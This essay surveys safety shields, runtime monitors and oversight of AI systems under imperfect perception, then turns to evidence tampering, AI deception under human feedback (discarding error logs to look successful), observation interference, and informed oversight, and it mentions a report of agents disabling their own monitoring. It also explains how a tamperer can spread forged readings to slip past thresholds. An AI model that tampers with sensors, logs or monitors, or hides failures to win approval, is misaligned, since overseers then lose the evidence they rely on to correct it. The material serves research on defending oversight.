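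In a POMDP, each observation depends only on the current state, but this is often untrue of cameras. Suppose the cart is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the network outputs "safe" with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. One "safe" output raises the overseer's belief that the cart is safe to 0.82, and three in a row raise it to 0.99. But if the errors come from a shadow that doesn't move, the second and third images add no new information, and the belief should stay at 0.82.

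### Belief-support shields

The strictest design ignores the probabilities and keeps only the belief support, which is the set of states that are still possible. After each action and observation, the new support contains every state the system could have reached from the old support that could also have produced the observation. This is the knowledge rule for an overseer that remembers everything it has seen.

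*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) calls a support "winning" if some way of acting from it is certain to avoid the unsafe states and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. In the cart example, positions 6 and 7 are both possible, so another "go" might take the cart to 8. The shield therefore blocks "go", even though the probability of reaching 8 is only about 0.06.

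If the system starts from a winning support, any agent that takes only permitted actions has probability 0 of entering an unsafe state, however long it runs. The designer needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. This safety guarantee holds even if the list includes impossible transitions, as long as it doesn't omit any possible ones. To guarantee that the goal also stays reachable, the list must be exact.

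Carr and colleagues tested the shield on agents learning by trial and error in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of hidden traps. Over 5,000 episodes without the shield, one type of agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes while learning and 1,023 afterwards. It never broke the rule with the shield on. When the experimenters removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent broke the rule in 1,867 episodes while learning and 502 afterwards, so it had partly relied on the shield instead of learning to avoid the danger. Removing the shield gradually reduced these numbers to 27 and 5.

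A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which limits the method to small models. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts, compute a shield for each part, and permit an action only if all the shields do. For a trap maze with 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing shields for parts of 145 states took 27 minutes.

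Dividing the model doesn't help if glare can occasionally cause errors of any size, because such errors make knowledge impossible, as they did with the cart's sensor. The other designs therefore use some information about how likely each error is.

### Conformal shields

Instead of listing every possible state, a shield can use a smaller set that probably contains the true one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build such a shield in three steps:

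1. Leaving perception aside, calculate for each state and action the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps that any later choices could achieve. Allow the action in that state if this probability is at most λ.
2. Calibrate the network to output a set of states that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.
3. At run time, permit an action only if step 1 allows it in every state in the set.

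The second step uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the engineer takes labelled images that played no part in training and looks up the probability that the network gave to the true state in each. If that probability was at least 0.08 in 95 per cent of the images, the network's set for a new image contains every state to which it gives 0.08 or more. (The exact method adds a small correction for the number of images.)

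The resulting guarantee is

P(true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is an average over the calibration images and the new one, not a guarantee for each state, so the sets can be very reliable in the middle of the track and unreliable near the edge.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. A change in how the system acts can violate it, because the system then visits different states. Suppose the sets contain the cart's true position 60 per cent of the time at positions 7 and 8 and 99 per cent elsewhere. If one calibration image in ten comes from positions 7 and 8, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95 per cent. If a new controller keeps the cart at those positions half the time, coverage falls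 to about 80 per cent, even though the network has not changed.

A shield itself causes this problem, because it changes how the system acts. Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that a permitted action meets the limit in step 1 with probability at least 1 − α, but they don't prove this because their calibration data come from a system without the shield. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether that would establish the guarantee.

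They tested the shield on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway's centre line like an aircraft. Its network learned to recognise 15 states from camera images, each a combination of one of five distances from the line and one of three headings. The robot can go straight, left or right. If the set includes a state near the left edge and one near the right edge, the shield may find no action that is safe in both. The system is then "stuck" and has to stop, take another image or call a person. Raising the confidence level made the sets larger, which reduced failures but left the robot stuck more often.

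### Interval shields

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures the network's error rates separately for each state, so the rates don't depend on which states the system visits. A new controller changes how often the cart is at position 8, but not how often the network mistakes position 8 for 6. But fog can change that error rate, which would invalidate the measurements.

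Error rates measured from a limited number of images are uncertain, so the shield uses an interval for each one. Suppose the engineer has 100 labelled images of the cart at position 8, and the network never mistook one for position 6. The true rate of that error could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 11 positions and 11 possible outputs, there are 121 such rates, and the shield relies on all the intervals being right at once. Dividing the 5 per cent allowance for error equally among them raises the upper limit in this example to 8.1 per cent.

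Each combination of error rates within the intervals leads to a different belief, so the shield tracks a set of beliefs, which Scarbro and Mangal call an envelope. Suppose the probability that the cart is safe is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs "safe" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the cart is safe, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it isn't. When it outputs "safe", the lowest possible belief is

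0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6 it would permit the signal, while the interval shield would refuse.

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. The shield therefore uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find upper and lower limits on the probability of each state. The set defined by these limits includes every possible belief and may include some impossible ones, so the simplification can only make the shield refuse more actions.

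The guarantee has two parts. If all the true error rates lie within their intervals, then at every step each permitted action has probability at least β of being one that a shield with perfect perception would allow. Let γ be the minimum probability that an action allowed under perfect perception keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. For a run of H steps that starts in the safe set,

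P_data[ P_run(safe for all H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ.

The outer probability is over the engineer's draw of labelled data. With probability at least λ (here a confidence level, not a limit on risk), the intervals computed from that data contain the true rates. The inner probability is over runs of the resulting system. An engineer who happened to draw misleading images gets no guarantee for any run.

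### From one step to many

The guarantee weakens quickly as the exponent H grows, just as small risks added up over the cart's signals. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of safety falls from 0.95 for one step to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for 20 steps.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the guarantee with 200 simulated runs per setting. One test was a taxiing task like the robot's, with error rates from a real taxiing network. The other was a trap maze with 50 states and only three possible observations. These are the results when the simulator drew the error rates at random from within the intervals:

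| Task and threshold β | Guaranteed safe | Runs without failure | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 20 steps, 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 12% |
| Taxiing, 20 steps, 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| Taxiing, 20 steps, 0.95 | 35.8% | 66% | 26.5% |
| Maze, 25 steps, 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% | 65% |
| Maze, 25 steps, 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% | 81% |

The system did much better than the guarantee, which multiplies the worst case at every step. But it still failed in at least a quarter of its runs, which is too often for a taxiing system to be fit for use. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining failures mainly to the network, whose outputs often leave several positions plausible.

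Conformal shields lose reliability at the same rate if each set contains the true state with probability 0.95 and the misses are independent.

### What the extra safety costs

The next table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The point-estimate shield keeps a single belief and treats the measured error rates as exact.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: finished | Maze: failed | Maze: stuck | Maze: finished |
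|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Belief-support | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The belief-support shield prevented most failures by blocking almost everything. The taxiing task had no winning support, so the shield's guarantee never applied there. Some of the stuck runs would have ended in failure, so not all of them were needless refusals. But with a slightly lower threshold, the point-estimate shield finished 63 per cent of its taxiing runs, failed in 36 per cent and got stuck in 1 per cent. Compared with that setting, the interval shield loses about one successful run for every failure it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a crash is than a halt.

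Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, testing all of them on the simulated taxiway network. At a confidence level of 99.5 per cent, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs, got stuck in 85.5 per cent and finished 2 per cent. At 95 per cent, it never got stuck but failed in 75 per cent of runs. The interval shield failed in 32 per cent, got stuck in 46 per cent and finished 22 per cent. The conformal shield uses each image separately, so it cannot rule out a state based on earlier images. The comparison didn't test what happens when exchangeability fails.

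The interval shield adds little when perception is already good. In a pole-balancing task where the network's output almost identified the state, at least 97 per cent of runs finished under every shield that could be used, each at its best setting. The interval shield is also slow. It took 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, against about 9 microseconds for the point-estimate shield, and it could not handle a task with 344 states. A version that needs less computation samples some of the possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all. It ran on every task, but it has no guarantee because it may miss the worst belief.

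### Robust Markov monitors

A shield requires a model of how each action changes the state. A monitor can instead observe a system from outside and raise an alarm when danger is likely. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that assess a physical situation, not an AI's conduct. After each sequence of observations, the monitor estimates the risk, which is the probability that the system will break the safety rule within the next h steps.

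They define the ideal monitor as the one with the smallest average squared error among all monitors that see the same observations. For each sequence of observations, it outputs the average risk over all the histories that could have produced that sequence. Its estimate can therefore be wrong in every case. Suppose a certain reading comes from a safe cart nine times in ten and otherwise from a cart about to crash. The ideal monitor estimates the risk at 0.1, but the real risk is always 0 or 1. The monitor misses every crash if the alarm level is 0.2, and nine out of ten alarms are false if it is 0.05.

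They call a monitor cautious if its estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every possible sequence of observations. A cautious monitor may therefore miss the same crashes as the ideal one. The definition rules out only underestimates that come from a poor model of the system.

To build a cautious monitor, Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for the probability of each transition from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these intervals. They prove that the monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, and that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs tends to infinity.

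Neither theorem covers the point at which an engineer stops collecting data. The learning rule starts with a very wide interval, gives it the weight of a few observations, and averages it with the real data. Suppose the interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with the weight of ten observations, and a transition then happens 9 times out of 90. The new interval is 0.091 to 0.189. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the same data is about 0.05 to 0.18, so the true probability could easily lie below the learned interval.

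The tests used simulated systems with noisy observations: an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot tracking another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. On moderately sized models, the learned monitors caught at least as many dangerous situations as the ideal monitor at every alarm level, and raised only slightly more false alarms. In one robot task, a monitor that used single estimates instead of intervals underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did.

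The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner couldn't see some of the state variables, so no model it could form matched the true system. There, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Large models also caused problems. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and learning on a model twice as large didn't finish within 12 hours.

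### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

An overseer that refuses to act may leave a moving car without instructions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) avoids this by correcting what the controller receives. Its method finds a set of states that could have produced the perception network's output, picks the riskiest, and passes it to the controller as the true state. If the car ahead may be 20 to 30 metres away, the controller brakes as though it were 20.

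The corrected system provably stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the set always contains the true state, and any control that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking usually satisfies the last condition. Steering may not, because a sharp turn away from the left edge of the lane is dangerous if the car is actually near the right edge.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, with every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, 45 ended in a collision or lane departure, all of them in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average.

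The other 12 still failed because the set didn't always contain the true state. Miao and colleagues had trained a second network to produce the sets, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of driving, and on new data only 91.2 per cent of the sets contained the true state. The method has no needless refusals in the usual sense, since the car always gets an instruction. Instead, it causes unnecessary caution, and the car keeps driving when the set is wrong.

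### Choosing which sensor to query

All these designs take the observations as given, but an overseer can sometimes choose what to observe. Asking whether the cart's position is odd or even can resolve the question when the reading is 7, but doesn't help when it is 3.

Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a monitor to make such choices. A simulated robot carries a chemical between two laboratories while other agents move around. At each step the monitor can query one of ten sensors or none. Each sensor covers only a few places and misses 15 per cent of what is there. Training rewards the monitor for reducing its uncertainty about whether the robot will break a safety rule within the next k steps. It also penalises each query, and more heavily if the monitor switches to a different sensor.

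They measured the predictions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. This table shows the results for three values of k:

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | Perfect sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained monitor also spent about 12 per cent less on queries than the random one when looking one and three steps ahead. Some error remains even with perfect sight, because the robot and the other agents move partly at random, and this error grows as the monitor looks further ahead.

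Better predictions should reduce both false clearances and needless refusals, but the training doesn't distinguish between the two errors. It rewards lower uncertainty on average, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster counts as very little uncertainty. The monitor may therefore use its queries on situations where danger and safety are about equally likely, and leave an unlikely danger unchecked. To prevent that, a designer would have to make missed dangers count for more in training.

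## Protecting the evidence from tampering

A shield built on measured error rates fails if someone makes the camera wrong exactly when a wrong picture is useful. Tampering means any change to sensors, records or reports that breaks their link to the facts they should show. A knowledge rule creates a motive for tampering. Under the state rule, the cart may go only if it is at position 7 or lower, so anyone who wants it to go has to move it there. Under the knowledge rule, the overseer's program checks whether the reading is 6 or lower, so they can either move the cart or change the reading.

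Tampering passes the test that the designer used in place of the knowledge rule, but it can't satisfy the rule itself, because nobody can know that an unsafe cart is safe. The test matched K(safe) in a model where every reading was within 1 of the true position, and a tampered run lies outside that model.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

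### One tampered run is enough

Without tampering, a reading of 3 means that the cart is at position 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the designer adds to the model a single run in which the cart is at 9 and someone has set the reading to 3. The overseer then no longer knows at a reading of 3 that the cart is safe, even in the runs where the sensor works perfectly. It still knows this at a reading of 4. If the tamperer can produce any reading, the overseer never knows that the cart is safe, just as when sensor errors can be of any size.

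*Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) describes the general result for networks whose members may be byzantine, meaning that they can depart from their programs in any way, including by lying. No agent in such a network can ever know that a particular event took place, even in a run where every agent works correctly. The proof formalizes the brain-in-a-vat scenario. For every point, the model contains another where the agent has the same local state but everything recorded in it is fake, including the agent's memories of its own actions. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) allows an agent to remember actions it never performed, so an overseer's own log entry "sensor inspected at noon" may be as false as the sensor's reading.

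The overseer loses knowledge because these faults can produce false evidence. Kuznets points out that crashes and lost messages do much less damage, since a machine that fails in those ways leaves things out but never does anything its program doesn't call for. If the cart's sensor can stop reporting but can't show a false number, a reading of 3 still gives the overseer knowledge.

The rule determines what a tamperer has to do to cause a false clearance. Under "act only if known safe", the tamperer has to forge a reading, because a blank sensor stops the cart. Under "act unless known unsafe", blanking the sensor or switching off an alarm is enough.

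An overseer can sometimes discover that its evidence is false. An intact sensor never shows 12, so a reading of 12 proves that something is wrong. Likewise, *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) notes that agents can sometimes know they are faulty. Kuznets and colleagues explain that an agent can learn this, for instance, by comparing the actions it remembers with the ones its program prescribes. But *Fire!* (2021) points out that agents can never know they are *not* faulty. Since the overseer's whole local state is the reading, this means it can never know that the reading is genuine.

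### Knowledge conditional on an intact channel

If the overseer can never know that the cart is safe, the knowledge rule forbids every signal. The usual repair is to require less. The overseer may signal if it knows that the cart is safe *provided that the channel is intact*, where the channel is everything between the cart and the overseer's reading:

K(intact → safe).

This is a special case of the definition of belief in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge* (Moses and Shoham, 1993). The paper defines belief in terms of knowledge, whereas philosophers have often described knowledge as justified true belief. Given a fixed assumption α, an agent believes φ if it knows that α implies φ. In symbols, Bᵅφ stands for K(α → φ).

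When the reading is 3, the cart is at 2, 3 or 4 at every point where the channel is intact, so K(intact → safe) holds and the overseer may signal. This is also true for every other reading from −1 to 6.

The guarantee is weaker than the original one. Whenever the overseer signals, the cart is safe if the channel is intact, so a false clearance can happen only when the channel is not intact. That is enough for most work on distributed systems because, as Kuznets explains, a correct agent that acts on this kind of belief is always right, and a faulty agent wasn't going to follow its program anyway. A safety rule has to cover the faulty cases too, because the cart does the same damage at position 9 whether or not someone forged the reading.

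The repair also leaves the program unchanged. "Signal at 6 or lower" is still the right test, as it was before the designer thought of tampering. Earlier, the designer had left the tampered runs out of the model without saying so. Excluding them is now an explicit assumption, so people can ask what supports it.

The definition doesn't require any support for the assumption. Friedman and Halpern remark that Moses and Shoham are concerned with what follows from an assumption, not with how the agent came to make it. An overseer whose sensor sits in a locked steel box has the same conditional knowledge as one whose sensor anyone can reach, if both get the same reading. Both also automatically "believe" that their channel is intact, because K(intact → intact) is true of every agent.

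At a reading of 12, the repaired rule gives an absurd result. The overseer knows that the channel is not intact, so, as in the rule for stopping the rolling cart, it counts as knowing that anything follows from "the channel is intact", and the rule permits the signal. Friedman and Halpern mention that Moses and Shoham examined variants of their definition for cases where the assumption conflicts with what the agent knows. For the cart, the designer can add a condition so that the overseer signals only if K(intact → safe) holds and it doesn't know that the channel has failed.

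### What a reading of 3 is worth

A designer can use probabilities to calculate how much depends on the assumption. Suppose again that all 11 positions are equally likely, and that an intact sensor is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise off by 1, equally often in either direction. An intact sensor then reads 3 one time in eleven, and the cart is always safe when it does.

Now suppose a fault replaces the reading with 3 in 1 per cent of cases, at random. Honest 3s make up 0.99 × 1/11 = 9 per cent of all cases, and the fault adds another 1 per cent. In three-elevenths of the faulty cases the cart is at 8, 9 or 10. The chance that the cart is unsafe when the reading is 3 is therefore

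(0.01 × 3/11) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

If the replacement still happens in 1 per cent of all cases, but only when the cart is unsafe, the chance is

0.01 ÷ (1/11 + 0.01) ≈ 9.9 per cent.

A belief threshold of 0.95 permits the signal after a random fault and forbids it after a targeted one, but an engineer who measured only how often the sensor got stuck at 3 would report 1 per cent in both cases. If someone forged a 3 every time the cart was unsafe, the chance would be 75 per cent.

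The higher figure can arise by accident. A jolt that throws the cart forward to position 9 and also jams the sensor at 3 has the same effect as a person who forges the reading. The figure depends on whether the evidence tends to fail when the danger is real.

A careful tamperer can do better than always showing 3. Suppose the tamperer spreads the forged readings over all the numbers up to 6, in proportion to how often each occurs without tampering. The chance that the cart is unsafe is then about 1.5 per cent at each of these readings, so the 0.95 threshold permits them all, including the forgeries.

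These calculations assume that the overseer knows how often tampering happens and when. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, make the same point about a person working with an AI assistant. If the person knows how the assistant behaves, interference makes them less certain but doesn't make their probabilities wrong. But an overseer who has never considered tampering will see a reading of 3 and conclude that the cart has zero chance of being unsafe, which will be wrong in some cases, possibly one in ten or more.

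### When training rewards appearances

An AI's training partly determines whether it has a reason to tamper. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's attempts at a task and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the paper's model, people see only part of what happened, such as a log file, and use it to estimate how good each attempt was. Training then maximises their estimate instead of the real value.

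In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards any error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log either way. A failed one leaves an error message if the AI installed normally and no trace if it discarded the messages. In the second case, the judges can't tell that the AI tried and failed rather than never tried, which would be less bad. Unless they are suspicious enough when the log shows no trace of CUDA, discarding the messages gets better ratings and the AI learns to do it. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the judges would have to be for the AI to switch to normal installation, and in simulations it switched at exactly that point.

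An AI shows *deceptive inflation* when, compared with the best behaviour, its behaviour looks better to the judges and makes them overestimate its results by more on average. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the AI makes the judges underestimate its results less than the best behaviour would, but gets worse results. For example, if judges tend to read a silent log as laziness, the AI may learn to produce long logs they don't want.

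The cart also illustrates overjustification. Suppose it has useful work to do at position 7, which is safe, but the overseer often refuses to signal there because the reading is 7 or 8. An AI that earns approval for signals may park the cart at position 5 and leave the work undone, because the reading there is always 6 or lower and the overseer is never in doubt.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, and the best one does not look best, then the one that looks best involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a behaviour looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The behaviour that looks best has a larger gap than the best behaviour, because it looks better but is worse. So its average overestimate must be larger (deceptive inflation), its average underestimate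 must be smaller (overjustification), or both. The theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations.

Training can sometimes correct for what the judges can't see. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact account of what the judges would infer from each log. The algorithm then found the best behaviour in three cases, though they consider one of these successes luck. In the fourth, the AI still discarded its error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI discards error messages, so the judges' choices contain no information about how much they would mind it doing so.

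### When a helpful assistant interferes

Rewarding an AI for real results removes its motive to impress the judges. Emmons and colleagues study this case as a game in which the AI and a person want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is.

In the paper's version of the CUDA example, the installation succeeds half the time, and someone has turned logging off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The AI therefore does best by turning logging back on, even though the log will show when its installation fails.

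But even this AI sometimes has reason to show the person less. An action *interferes* with observations, in their definition, if some other action would have had the same effects on the world and given the person strictly more information. They find three reasons for interfering:

- **The AI knows something it can't say.** A person is choosing a version of CUDA from a list, and only the AI knows which versions work with the other software. If all it can do is remove items from the list, it should remove the versions that don't work.
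- **The AI needs to learn what the person wants.** A person is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing, and the AI wants to know whether they prefer computers built for graphics. By making one of the two look like a graphics machine, it can find out from the choice and use the answer later.
- **The person makes mistakes.** One of two settings is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7, equally often. A full manual gives the exact value of each, while a summary identifies only the better one, which is worth 4 on average. If people err more often when two options are close in value, the summary can lead to better choices. With the error model in the paper, they get an average of about 3.93 from the summary and 3.86 from the manual.

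Free communication in both directions removes the first two reasons. The third can arise even when both sides know the same things. Emmons and colleagues note that real communication takes time and that people and AIs may misunderstand each other, so they expect the first two reasons to matter in practice too.

Whether removing items from the list hides or reveals information depends on what the person knows about the AI. A person who knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that don't work learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, while a person who doesn't know why items are missing learns less. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged this way, by the AI's whole strategy instead of its single actions, the person and the AI can always achieve the best result without it. However, the strategy may require the person to interpret what they see in unnatural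 ways.

### Spoiling evidence by accident

An AI may also spoil evidence because nobody told it not to. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes in what people know or believe that are not part of an AI's stated objective. The AI can cause false beliefs, or move things so that people no longer know where they are. It can also make a true belief false by changing the world unseen. The overseer's sensor and records may then be intact but out of date.

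Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. The floor is wet. A person can't see this, but a sign warns of it. A robot rewarded only for finishing quickly walks over the sign and knocks it down, and the person slips. The researchers gave the robot an extra reward for how well the person could be expected to do afterwards, given what the person would have seen. The robot then walked around the sign, which took two more steps. When they calculated the extra reward as if the person could see everything, the robot knocked the sign down again, because a person who could see the wet floor wouldn't need a sign.

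This method protects people's results but not their evidence. In another test, a person who saw food in an open cupboard would not know it had expired, and would eat it and fall ill. The robot learned to close the cupboard. That protects the person, but an overseer would not want an AI to hide a fact whenever it predicts that the overseer will misuse it. Klassen and colleagues also note that the reward can't penalise a false belief unless it leads to a worse result for the person. They wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, and how a robot would learn them is an open problem.

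### A separate rule for the channel

The simplest remedy is a second rule that forbids the AI to alter sensors, records or reports. Engineers can enforce part of this rule through the system's design, for example by sealing the sensor or giving the AI no permission to edit the logs. Tampering can remain possible as long as it is rare enough for the overseer to keep to its threshold. If someone forges a reading of 3 only when the cart is unsafe, the forgeries must stay below about 0.48 per cent of all cases for a threshold of 0.95, and below about one case in 11,000 for a threshold of 0.999.

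But whether the channel is intact is a fact about the world, like whether the cart is safe. A rule about it is therefore another state rule, and the overseer can apply it only through evidence, such as an unbroken seal or an access log, which someone can also forge. A designer can add a guard to watch the seal and a camera to watch the guard, but eventually has to assume that one of the safeguards works. Adding safeguards helps when the one the designer trusts is harder to tamper with.

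The rule also needs a definition of tampering that is neither too broad nor too narrow. A ban on every action that gives the overseer less information would forbid useful summaries and filters, and Emmons and colleagues prove that in some situations every optimal strategy includes such an action. If the rule only banned touching the sensor, a robot could still knock over a sign or move the cart after the reading.

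### Independent sources

An overseer with several sources doesn't have to trust each one. A single report guarantees nothing about the world, because its source may be faulty. But if at most f sources are faulty and f + 1 report the same thing, at least one of those reports comes from a source that isn't faulty, so what they report is true. Kuznets derives this in a logic with an operator called *hope*, which represents what a listener can safely conclude from a message, namely that if the sender isn't faulty, it believes what it says.

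Suppose three sensors watch the cart and at most one is compromised. If any two show 6 or lower, at least one of them is intact, so the cart is at 7 or lower and the overseer can signal. A compromised sensor can't block the signal for long, because once the cart is at 5 or lower, the two intact sensors always show 6 or lower. With only two sensors, a compromised one could keep the cart waiting forever by always showing 11.

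The number of sensors matters less than whether one cause can corrupt several at once. The next table gives the chance that the cart is unsafe when every available sensor reads 3. Each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck at 3.

| When sensors get stuck at 3 | One sensor | Two sensors, separate causes | Two sensors, same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.7% | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Only when the cart is unsafe | 9.9% | 0.6% | 14.3% |

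If both sensors always fail together, two readings of 3 are stronger evidence of a fault than one. Because of ordinary errors, two working sensors both show 3 in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for a single sensor. The shared fault makes both sensors show 3 as often as it would make one show 3, so it accounts for a larger share of the pairs.

Sources that look separate often share a link. Kuznets and colleagues note that one faulty agent in a chain of messages can fabricate evidence for anything. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) cites a result by Schlögl and Schmid that f + 1 chains of such reports are enough for belief if the chains are disjoint. Two cameras that send their pictures through the same server therefore count as one source if the server may be faulty. The same applies if the supervised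 AI summarises both pictures for the overseer. For this reason, *Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026), a conceptual proposal without experiments, requires at least one relevant signal that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on.

The main objection is that the limit f is an assumption, and a capable AI may break it. Random faults rarely affect two sensors at once, but an AI that needs to fool two sensors has a reason to look for both. Hiding one of them helps only while the AI can't find it or infer from the overseer's behaviour that it exists.

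### Follow-up experiments

An overseer who doubts a reading can test the channel, for example by having someone place a dummy cart at position 9 and checking whether the sensor shows 8, 9 or 10. If the test detects 90 per cent of forgeries and never raises a false alarm, a clean result after a reading of 3 lowers the chance that the cart is unsafe from 9.9 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

That figure depends on the test being as hard to cheat as the designer thinks. A tamperer who can recognise the dummy will leave the sensor alone until the test is over. If the test result reaches the overseer through the same corrupted channel, a clean result provides no evidence and the chance remains 9.9 per cent. A better test would check the reading itself, for instance by sending a person to look at the cart, but the overseer can't do that for every signal.

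For complicated systems, the overseer may need an AI to design the experiment, and the experiment may then become a means of tampering. It could disturb a working sensor and produce false evidence of a problem, or it could give the AI access to equipment it couldn't reach before. The overseer can insist on experiments simple enough for a person to understand, but these may not expose tampering that no person would have thought of.

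### Approving the plan instead of the result

An AI gains nothing by forging a reading that the overseer doesn't use. For example, the overseer with a clock could approve the cart's first seven moves regardless of the reading. The approval still depends on the clock and the starting position, but the overseer may be able to protect those more easily than the reading.

Lang and colleagues describe the extreme case, which they call unrealistic, of a judge who knows exactly how the AI chooses its actions and how the world responds. Such a judge could give correct feedback without observing anything that happened, by working out how well the AI would do on average.

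In a less demanding version, the AI draws two proposals independently, carries out one, and has the overseer rate the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the ratings, it affects the other proposal's rating, so tampering doesn't directly earn approval for itself. This protection fails if the AI gains lasting control of the ratings, because it can then approve any proposal.

Both versions also require the overseer to foresee what a plan will do. For seven moves of a cart, this takes simple arithmetic. For a program of 50,000 lines, the overseer may have no idea which line disables a sensor, even if the AI knows. The overseer would then need a way to elicit that knowledge from the AI, whose answers, like other evidence, may be false.

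## Getting the AI to tell the overseer what it knows

An overseer who can't find the line of a program that disables a sensor has to rely on the AI that wrote it. The aim is that whatever the AI knows about safety, the overseer should know too. As a formula:

K_AI φ → K_O φ, for every fact φ that bears on safety.

K_AI φ means that the AI knows φ, and K_O φ means that the overseer knows it.

Under the strict definition of knowledge, an overseer who has the program already knows everything that follows from it, so the formula would be true before the AI reported anything. The formula imposes a requirement only if "knows" means what an agent can work out with the time and ability it has.

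The formula also has to cover more than whether the cart is safe. An AI that can tell only whether the cart's position is odd or even doesn't know whether the cart is safe, so a formula that covered only safety wouldn't require it to tell the overseer anything. But if the AI reports "odd", an overseer with a reading of 7 knows enough to signal, as with the two overseers who pooled their evidence.

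### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this problem *informed oversight*. In his setting, an overseer trains an AI by rewarding its actions. Suppose the AI is asked to write an original story but copies one from an obscure book. The AI knows where the text came from, but even an overseer more capable than the AI may never find the book, and may reward the copy as original work.

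Christiano also argued that an overseer who knows everything the AI knows can train it safely. The overseer rewards each action a with its expected value, r = E[U(a)], where U measures how good the outcome is. If the AI always picks the action with the highest reward, it picks the one the overseer expects to turn out best. Nothing the AI knows could change that judgement, because the overseer knows it too. The argument assumes that the AI keeps choosing this way after training.

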